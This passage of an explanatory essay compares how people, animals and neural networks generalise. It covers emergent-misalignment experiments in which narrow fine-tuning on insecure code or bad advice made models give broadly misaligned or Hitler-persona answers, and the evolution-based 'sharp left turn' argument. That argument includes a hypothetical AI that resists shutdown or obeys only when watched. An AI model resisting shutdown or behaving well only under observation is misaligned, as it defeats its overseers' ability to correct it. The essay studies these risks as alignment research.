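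An invented example shows how permission would change the inference. Suppose that 1% of possible assistants are malicious, that a malicious one puts a flaw in half of its programs, and that an honest one does so by accident in 5%. The probability that the assistant is malicious rises from 1% to about 9% after one flawed program, 50% after two and 91% after three. If the user had asked for a flawed program, both kinds of assistant would have supplied it, and the probability would stay at 1%. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

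The explanation also covers results that have nothing to do with malice. A model fine-tuned to use nineteenth-century names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of that century. Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Wang and colleagues split GPT-4o's activity into many features and looked for those that became stronger in misaligned versions. The most influential one also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models less so. A misaligned model also recovered after training on only 120 examples of secure code, which makes more sense if its earlier character was still available.

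If the model literally performed this inference, it would assign a probability close to 1 to the villain character after 6,000 flawed programs, but it gave bad answers to the selected questions only a fifth of the time. Defenders of the theory can reply that villains often behave normally, or that brief fine-tuning is a poor approximation to ideal inference. A character who is careless about code but otherwise decent also fits every training example, and explaining why the model doesn't adopt that character requires an inductive bias. This might be a simplicity bias, if being bad in general is simpler for the model to represent than being bad only at code.

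Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the explanation is. They attribute some very unhuman behaviour, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to the model portraying a knowledgeable character badly. They may be right, but the theory becomes hard to test if any unhuman answer can be explained this way.

### The closest experiments on people

Around 1970, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed a similar theory about people. According to his self-perception theory, people often have no direct access to their own attitudes, so they infer them as an observer would, from what they did and the circumstances. Someone who notices that she always volunteers to help concludes that she is generous, though she has less reason to think so if she was paid.

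Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser had already tested how far one act carries over to others, in a California experiment published in 1966. They asked householders either to display a small sign or to sign a petition, in support of either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, someone else asked these householders, and others who had received no earlier request, for permission to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front garden. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had been asked to display the small sign about driving. In the other three groups, where the first request had involved a different cause, a different action or both, between 47% and 48% agreed.

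Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favour may come to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things. Their results fit this idea, since even a petition about natural beauty made people more likely to agree to a road-safety sign. The results also show a generalisation gradient, with the largest effect when the first request most closely matched the second. However, each group had only about 20 people, and later reviews of similar experiments found a much smaller average effect.

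In people, the counterpart of permission is an outside reason for acting, such as a reward. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing. Some drew for a promised certificate, some received the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and some received nothing. All the children drew, but only the first group could explain their drawing by the reward. One to two weeks later, that group spent 8.6% of their free time drawing, compared with 18.1% for the children given a surprise certificate and 16.7% for those given nothing.

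A much larger experiment on attitudes did not find such an effect. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) had 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write an essay. Some wrote against their own opinion after the experimenter stressed that they were free to refuse, and others were simply told to. The two groups' attitudes did not differ significantly afterwards, although self-perception theory and its main rival, cognitive dissonance theory, both predict that they should. Writing against one's opinion did shift attitudes compared with writing a neutral essay. So in this case, permission makes a clearer difference to language models than an outside reason makes to people.

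None of these experiments shows that teaching someone one bad habit makes them bad in general, and such an experiment would be unethical. The analogy is also incomplete because the model in the insecure-code experiment did not write the flawed programs it learned from, so it had no acts of its own to interpret. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether authorship matters by training GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by another model. The training examples included an instruction to answer wrongly. When the researchers later repeated that instruction with unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong answers and 21.6% after training on the other model's. Self-perception theory gives no reason to expect a learner's own acts to affect it less.

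### Explanations from training alone

Gradient descent is a more plausible explanation for the trivia result. A model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them changes its weights less. In two other models, Dubiński and colleagues found more misalignment after training on answers to which the model had initially assigned lower probability.

As in Holton and colleagues' plant experiment, training a language model on one input should also change its responses to other inputs that it represents in a similar way. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with six language models and four sets of bad training examples. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between the model's activity for each of 822 ordinary chatbot requests and its average activity for the training examples. After fine-tuning, another model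 scored the answers for evil from 0 to 100. Requests closer to the training examples tended to get more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training set, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

This is a generalisation gradient like the ones Shepard studied, although a rank correlation can't show whether the curve is exponential. The correlation also describes groups of up to 20 requests at similar distances, so predictions for single requests are less accurate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) likewise found that a model's activity before narrow training could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

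If models generalise by similarity, the form of the examples should matter as well as their moral content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as friendly recommendations. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average across the data sets they converted. When they instead instructed models without this fine-tuning to be evil, the answers showed no consistent relation to distance from the training examples. They conclude that fine-tuning does not install a general evil character.

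A finding by Dubiński and colleagues is even harder to explain by character. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models nearly always gave their name as Hitler with the instruction, and rarely or never without it. But the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, also made some of them call themselves Hitler at substantial rates. These models may have been responding to the similar wording, since a person reading the opposite instruction would have no reason to play Hitler.

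Distance, however, predicts only where a model will misbehave. It gives no reason to expect a model trained on insecure code to praise Nazis rather than become vague or add errors to recipes. The character explanation does predict what the bad behaviour will look like. Both explanations can be right if similarity determines how strongly the training affects a new situation and associations between kinds of behaviour determine what the model does there. Li and colleagues' results do rule out a single bad character that appears equally in every context. But their measure of distance depends on representations that the model learned from text, and requests may be close together in those representations partly because the same sort of person would answer them in the same way.

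### The confound of human text

Even if the character explanation is correct, it may reveal little about how learning works in general. The model was trained on billions of sentences by and about people, in which characters who cheat also tend to lie, and characters who act under orders are blamed less. Any good predictor of text has to reproduce such patterns, whatever its learning rule. Human-like generalisation of values is therefore weak evidence that people and networks learn by the same principles, because the model may have copied the human pattern from its training text. It may even have copied psychologists' theories of that pattern, since the text includes psychology textbooks.

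Two studies provide direct evidence that the training text matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which adding more text about badly behaved AIs to a model's early training made the resulting assistant behave worse, while adding more about well-behaved AIs had the opposite effect. But these models were also trained on much other human writing, so the experiments can't show what would happen without it.

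To tell whether language models copy associations from human text or generalise by a law they share with people, researchers would have to control which kinds of behaviour go together in the training text. They could invent a society and generate millions of sentences about its members with a simple program, since a language model would bring in human associations. Several versions of the text would share the same vocabulary and grammar but differ in which other traits cheats have. The researchers would train identical networks from scratch, one on each version, then fine-tune them all to cheat in trade and see what other behaviour changed.

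| Members who cheat in the text | Prediction if the network copies associations | Prediction if only similarity between situations matters |
|---|---|---|
| Also lie and hurt others | More lying and cruelty | More of whatever resembles cheating in trade |
| Are unusually honest and kind otherwise | More honesty and kindness | The same |
| Are like everyone else | No change outside trade | The same |

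A fair comparison would require the descriptions of trade, lying and cruelty to be equally similar to one another in every version, and the researchers would need to check this in the networks' representations. They could test permission the same way, by having orders excuse an act in some versions but not in others. If a network treated permitted cheating as harmless even where the text gave no such excuse, that would be good evidence that the effect comes from learning itself.

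The comparison would also need a matching experiment on people, who can't start from scratch. Volunteers could learn about the invented society from the same sentences, with made-up acts that have no moral meaning, and then practise one of the acts. If models and people generalise by a shared law, whatever part of the networks' generalisation stayed the same across all versions of the text should also appear in people. If nothing stayed the same, the likeness between models and people would come from what the models had read.

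## What an analogy can establish about AI

Many questions about AI concern systems that nobody has built yet, and people often forecast what those systems would do by comparing them with learners that already exist. The best-known forecast of this kind, based on an analogy with human evolution, is that a very capable AI would pursue goals its developers never intended. How seriously to take this forecast depends partly on what an argument from analogy can show in general.

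### When a likeness supports a prediction

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have living inhabitants because they resemble Earth. Like Earth, Mars orbits the sun, turns on an axis and has moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out this argument in a two-column table, a form that Mary Hesse introduced in 1966. Each row pairs a fact about Earth with the matching fact about Mars. Hesse pointed out that the facts within each column must also be connected. The moons of Mars are evidence of life there only if Earth's moon has something to do with life on Earth.

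The number of similarities doesn't measure the strength of an analogy. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" between lines. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so. Extra similarity can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which makes life on Mars slightly more plausible. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today. But cold hinders life, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars than for Mars today.

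Hesse required a causal connection between the shared features and the predicted one. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Metal points attract the fluid, so he suggested that they would attract lightning too, and he proposed an experiment to find out. He knew of no cause that linked the twelve properties to this one, only that they occurred together in the fluid.

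Paul Bartha (2010) sets two conditions for an argument by analogy. The shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome in the system we know, and there must be no known critical difference that would break this connection in the new system. His example comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. For rectangles, the connection is a proof. Two adjacent sides have a fixed sum, and two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The same holds for three positive numbers. For a box with sides *a*, *b* and *c*, the face areas *ab*, *bc* and *ca* have a fixed sum, and their product is the square of the volume, so the guess is right. The differences between rectangles and boxes don't affect the proof.

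### Theorems, mechanisms and likenesses

Researchers draw three kinds of conclusion from comparing brains, networks and evolution, and each needs different evidence.

The safest kind of analogy applies a theorem to two systems that both meet its assumptions. Water in a pipe and current in a wire obey equations of the same form, so an engineer can use one to calculate the other. Similarly, the guarantee that a simple rule will do about as well on new cases as on old ones holds for any learner, whatever it is made of. But the guarantee assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which is what people doubt when they worry about AI in unfamiliar situations.

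It is riskier to infer a shared mechanism from matching behaviour. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that neuroscientists who use networks as models of the brain often invite a logical fallacy. If a network works as the brain does, its activity should correlate with brain recordings, but such a correlation doesn't prove that the network works as the brain does. Similarly, two clocks can look identical and show the same time although one contains cogs and the other a microchip, so someone who knew only the clockwork one might wrongly conclude that both need winding.

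Guest and Martin also find that researchers apply the inference in only one direction. When a network mistakes a slightly altered photograph of a panda for a gibbon, which no person would do, researchers usually conclude that the network needs adjusting, and seldom that it is the wrong kind of model. A correlation can also be accidental. Guest and Martin cite a 2021 warning in which neural activity in mouse brains correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency.

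A match can be evidence of a shared mechanism, although this criticism is right that it isn't proof. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a network and the brain share a mechanism, and that a shared mechanism would produce the match 90% of the time. If other mechanisms would produce it 60% of the time, observing the match raises the chance to only 27%. If they would produce it 5% of the time, the chance rises to 82%. Guest and Martin allow for this kind of reasoning, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation, but they doubt that the field has enough good explanations to choose from. Shepard's law illustrates the difficulty, because so many different assumptions lead to an exponential curve that finding one is weak evidence for any particular cause.

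The riskiest inference is to predict an outcome that nobody has observed, in a system that differs from the known one in many ways. With no theorem to apply and no behaviour to match, the inference depends on whether the cause of the outcome is present in both systems. Guest and Martin borrow an example from the philosopher John Norton. If one sample of a chemical element melts at a certain temperature, other samples will too, but we can infer little about one piece of wax from another, because waxes are different mixtures. The two arguments have the same form, so we need to know the chemistry to judge which to trust.

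### The argument from evolution

Natural selection favours gene variants that leave more copies than their rivals. An organism's inclusive genetic fitness is its effect on how many copies of its genes, in itself and its relatives, reach later generations. Yet people use contraception, and very few men try to father hundreds of children through sperm banks.

Nate Soares (2022) argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that our ape ancestors couldn't reason about fitness, so selection could only give them drives such as hunger and sexual desire, which happened to produce offspring in their surroundings. When their descendants became able to understand fitness, they did not begin to eat and have sex for the sake of fitness, but kept the old drives and invented condoms.

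Soares expects something similar to happen in AI. He thinks a system will at some point become able to master fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but its alignment will not extend as far. He calls this a "sharp left turn". He imagines that a company trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games, and the company concludes that the AI will accept being shut down. When the AI's abilities suddenly improve, it works out that being shut down would prevent it from achieving almost any goal, and it begins to resist.

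He expects abilities to extend further than alignment because systems learn the same general lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, much as the laws of arithmetic apply to both apples and money. He sees nothing comparable that draws a system towards one particular goal. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same argument in a passage of *AGI Ruin* (2022) that Steven Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). Training corrects a learner's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but a learner with the wrong goal may do everything right in training, leaving no error to correct.

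Yudkowsky and Soares made the comparison again in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, the comparison is their main argument that training by gradient descent can't produce an aligned AI. The table sets out the analogy in Hesse's form.

| | Human evolution | AI training |
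|---|---|---|
| What the process favours | Gene variants that spread faster than their rivals | Behaviour that scores well in training |
| What the learner acquires | Drives that led to offspring in ancestral conditions | Whatever led to high scores in training |
| What changes later | Culture and technology provide new options | Greater abilities provide new options |
| Outcome | People often choose to have fewer children than they could | Predicted: the AI pursues something its developers did not intend |

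Part of this argument doesn't depend on evolution. Someone who has seen an AI accept shutdown in a thousand games can't tell whether it has learned to accept shutdown everywhere or only in games, because both rules fit all thousand cases. Every learner faces this problem, as with the untried bowls of oatmeal. The learner's inductive bias decides between the rules, and here the analogy is weaker, because selection built human drives out of hormones and neural circuits that already existed, while a language model starts from text in which people describe goals, promises and obedience. Selection produced drives rather than a wish for fitness, but we can't infer from this which rule gradient descent would produce.

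### Is fitness a goal?

Kaj Sotala objected in 2023 that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not a goal of selection. Selection favours bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote in some conditions, and bacteria that make neither in others, because making them takes energy. Sotala contrasted this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which was rewarded for winning throughout its training. If selection never consistently trained our ancestors towards one goal, people can't have abandoned such a goal. But developers can train an AI towards one goal from the start, which should make the AI easier to align.

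*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes a related objection about the word "gene", which can mean a particular stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity. Selection acts on the unit of heredity. If it favoured copies of the DNA itself, we might expect organisms to fill themselves with spare copies, but they generally make no more than they need.

Defenders of the analogy reply that it can hold without a single, constant target, as long as training can produce abstract drives, such as curiosity or concern for others, which the learner must work out how to satisfy. For nearly all of history, nobody could eradicate a disease. People then eradicated smallpox, in a very short time by evolutionary standards and without evolving any new drive. An AI with abstract drives might likewise begin to do things that nobody saw it do in training.

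Sotala accepts this but draws a different conclusion. Someone from the ancient world would have understood the wish to end a disease, and would probably have approved. If an AI's drives extended to new situations in the same way, its developers might still approve of the result. The example therefore shows that behaviour can change suddenly, but not that the change will be for the worse. It would be for the worse only if the drives had differed from the developers' wishes all along, in a way that training didn't reveal.

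### Did evolution fail?

Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), argues that human evolution has been a success, measured by the number of copies of human genes. On that measure, people have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence regularly led species to stop reproducing, he adds, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations that had died out that way, and we have found none.

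Critics answer that selection favours variants that increase their share of the population, even if the population shrinks as a result. Suppose carriers of a variant have 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but the variant also harms everyone, and once all have it, this harm reduces each individual's offspring by 20%. The variant will still spread to everyone. Each individual then leaves 1.1 × 0.8, or 0.88, times as many offspring as before, so a population that had been stable now shrinks by 12% each generation. A large population therefore does not prove that selection has produced the traits it favours, and people clearly pass up many chances to spread their own genes.

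Cannell replies that falling short of the maximum isn't failure, just as the richest person in the world isn't a failure for not owning everything. This somewhat weakens the claim that a mismatch must end in disaster, since people still have children and most want them. But the outcome for humans isn't settled, and many countries now have birth rates too low to maintain their populations. Cannell also acknowledges that we could not have observed our own extinction, which makes our survival weaker evidence than it looks.

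Selection can eventually correct low birth rates, because people who want large families will leave more descendants. Developers can similarly correct a misbehaving model by retraining it, but only while they control it. Soares and Yudkowsky expect that developers will have no chance to correct the first serious failure, and we can't learn from human population growth whether they are right.

### Why human abilities leapt

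Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap in ability had a cause that AI training lacks. Other animals pass on their genes but almost nothing they learn during their lives. People also pass on knowledge through culture, which sped up their progress because brains learn much faster than genomes change. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a generation of 20 years, while natural selection makes one adjustment to the genome. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survived in culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

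AI developers put most of their computing power into one large model. They don't train millions of models, delete them all, and keep only a slight change to the design of the next batch, so Pope thinks there is no store of wasted learning that a sudden change could put to use. He compares using evolution as a warning to worrying that all cars might explode because one company fitted landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can ignore that company's record because they know why its cars exploded and don't use landmines.

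Pope applies similar reasoning to contraception. Developers train a model in one environment and then use it in another, but modern people learn in modern surroundings, not on the savannah. They and their ancestors are therefore separate "training runs" of the same kind of brain. Whether this objection holds depends on what we count as the learner. If it is the brain, Pope is right. But if it is the lineage, whose genes specify what people find rewarding, then selection shaped those rewards in one environment and people now live with them in another.

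Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast, either because AI systems help with AI research or because they seek out new data for themselves. He expects these changes to be less abrupt than the rise of culture, and thinks developers could study them in current systems. He also expects alignment methods to keep working through them. As evidence, he compares eight such methods with eleven recent technical advances, and expects none of the methods to conflict catastrophically with any of the advances. But most of those advances made training more efficient or more stable, and none gave a model radically new options, so they are a weak test of whether the methods would keep working.

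Zvi Mowshowitz, in a response to Pope published later in 2023, questioned the claim that these changes would be less abrupt. If an AI could do the work of a human researcher, at machine speed and in many copies, he saw nothing to stop progress from becoming many times faster. This argument is about AI research and does not depend on human evolution. Mowshowitz may therefore be right about the speed of progress while Pope is right that evolution is no evidence for it.

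Byrnes thinks Pope's account of culture covers how people pass on ideas but omits how they judge which ideas are good and build on those. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data. People developed mathematics for centuries without any machine to check their proofs, because they could tell whether an idea made sense. Byrnes argues that an AI with this ability in every field could go arbitrarily far beyond human knowledge, and that the models available when he wrote had it only to a small degree.

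His account fits the contrast between the proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which a computer could check, and the two models' poor attempts to invent a training method. But these results don't show that AI abilities will increase sharply once models no longer need an outside judge, or that alignment would fail if that happened.

Byrnes traces much of the dispute to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems. Someone who imagines an AI working independently for years expects it to reach situations its training never covered, while someone who imagines people correcting it at every step expects far fewer surprises. Byrnes himself is mostly pessimistic.

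### Breeding and childhood as rival comparisons

Natural selection has no foresight, but AI developers can inspect a model and change its training. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* therefore compares training with animal breeding. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has made a similar comparison. He thinks people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably have those traits across the whole range of current human behaviour, but the breeding might fail for minds far more capable than ours. Soares accepts that developers have a better chance than natural selection because they can foresee problems, but he does not think current proposals make good use of that advantage.

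Pope prefers to compare AI training with one person's learning over a lifetime. A brain, like a network in training, receives constant feedback and adjusts its connections in response. On this view, evolution corresponds to the engineers who chose the network's design and its rewards.

Suppose an AI has accepted shutdown in a thousand training games and then becomes far more capable. The forecast of how it will behave depends on which of these comparisons we use.

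| Training compared with | Who or what does the correcting | Forecast for a real shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Nobody; some variants leave more copies than others | The AI resists if shutdown conflicts with the drives it acquired |
| Selective breeding | A breeder who checks each generation for the wanted trait | The AI accepts, unless the situation is very different from any that the breeder checked |
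| Learning in one lifetime | Inborn rewards, together with parents and teachers | The AI usually accepts if its training rewarded acceptance in varied situations, but may have learned to obey only when watched |

So three people could agree on every fact about the thousand games and still expect different results, because they disagree about which other learner the AI resembles. To settle this, we have to ask which comparison includes the cause of the behaviour we want to explain. If we want to know how constant feedback forms a learner's motives, a person's lifetime is a closer match than evolution, because parents correct a child who hits a sibling, while nobody corrected our ancestors for enjoying sex for its own sake.

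Childhood also differs from AI training in critical ways. Children inherit a tendency to care what others think of them. A network doesn't, but it may acquire something similar from human text. Gradient descent adjusts a network's connections directly, which a parent can't do to the connections in a child's brain. And the comparison isn't entirely reassuring, because a child punished for lying may learn to lie more carefully. Byrnes proposes another comparison, in which an imaginary designer builds the first people and wants them to have high fitness. He finds reasons for both reassurance and concern in it.

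In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist offers human evolution as empirical evidence. The optimist replies that she had hoped for evidence about AI, such as research on the inductive biases of gradient descent. Some evidence of this kind now exists, including the experiments that trained models on insecure code or ethical advice. A developer could not have used any of the three comparisons to predict which training would affect behaviour beyond the tasks trained on, so direct tests are a better guide where they are possible. The comparisons matter mainly for systems too capable to test safely.

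### Studying natural systems as a bet

An analogy too weak to support a forecast may still be a good reason to start a line of research. Nora Ammann calls the study of natural intelligence for the sake of AI safety an "epistemic bet", because nobody can know beforehand whether it will succeed. The bet is that intelligent behaviour is a real phenomenon with principles that hold, at least in part, across brains, societies, evolving populations and machines. If so, we can learn about future AI by studying systems that already exist. Ammann doesn't recommend relying on this approach alone, since a research field does well to pursue several.

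Ammann's case relies on an idea from Herbert Simon's book *The Sciences of the Artificial*. The same equations describe electricity from a nuclear power station and electricity from a coal plant, though neither imitates the other, so an electrician can ignore where the current came from. Simon argued that systems with different insides can behave alike when their behaviour depends on how their parts are organised and on only a few properties of each part. Ammann thinks an analogy is useful to the extent that two systems do the same job and we can describe how they do it without mentioning the details that differ.

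Ammann suggests that if we understand one system better than another, an analogy between them can help us decide what to look for in the less familiar one. For example, companies pursue profit, yet markets often still supply things that people value. Explaining why they do, and when they stop, might suggest how to keep an AI from pursuing a high score at the expense of its purpose. As an example of research on intelligence beyond brains, she cites the biologist Michael Levin's work on how groups of cells build a body, often reaching the right form despite disturbances. She also expects to learn from where an analogy fails.

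The comparison with electricity assumes that something like Maxwell's equations exists for intelligent behaviour, which the research still has to establish. Physicists could ignore the source of a current because they had those equations, but nobody has equally general ones for intelligent behaviour. Ammann accepts that any insight from an analogy must eventually be tested by experiment or mathematics.

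An analogy can guide research even if it turns out to be wrong. In the nineteenth century, some physicists compared atoms that give off light with vibrating tuning forks, and searched the colours of the light for the patterns that sound would produce. The comparison failed, and quantum mechanics later gave a quite different explanation. But because the physicists knew what to look for, they could notice when they didn't find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns of a worse outcome, in which an unproductive analogy survives because researchers collect only data that suit it.

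### A checklist and two cases

The table below lists questions for testing whether a finding about one learner carries over to an AI system, and applies them to two experiments. In the plant experiment by Holton and colleagues, learning a new rule interfered more with an old one when the two were similar than when they were very different. In the garden experiment by Flesch and colleagues, people learned two rules best when they practised each in a long block.

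| Question | Interference between similar tasks | Practice in long blocks |
|---|---|---|
| What does the finding predict about AI? | Further training will change a language model most on requests that it represents in a similar way | A network will learn two tasks best one at a time |
| What produces the outcome in the system we know? | In the small networks, similar tasks use the same connections, and gradient descent changes them for both | Not fully known; knowledge of trees helped people, and something protected what they had already learned |
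| Is that cause present in the AI system? | Yes, since language models also use the same weights for many tasks | Not in a standard network that learns both tasks by changing its weights |
| Could a known difference prevent the outcome? | Possibly, since a large model has more room to keep tasks apart | Yes, since training on the later task overwrites the earlier one |
| What happened in a direct test? | After training on bad examples, models gave worse answers to requests closer to those examples | An image network fell to chance on the earlier garden |
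| Does the finding carry over? | Yes, in direction but not in size | No |

The answer about blocks applies to learning that changes a network's weights, but not always to in-context learning. Russin and colleagues' transformer sometimes benefited from blocks when it learned in context. Anyone who uses the checklist therefore has to specify the kind of learning as well as the AI system.
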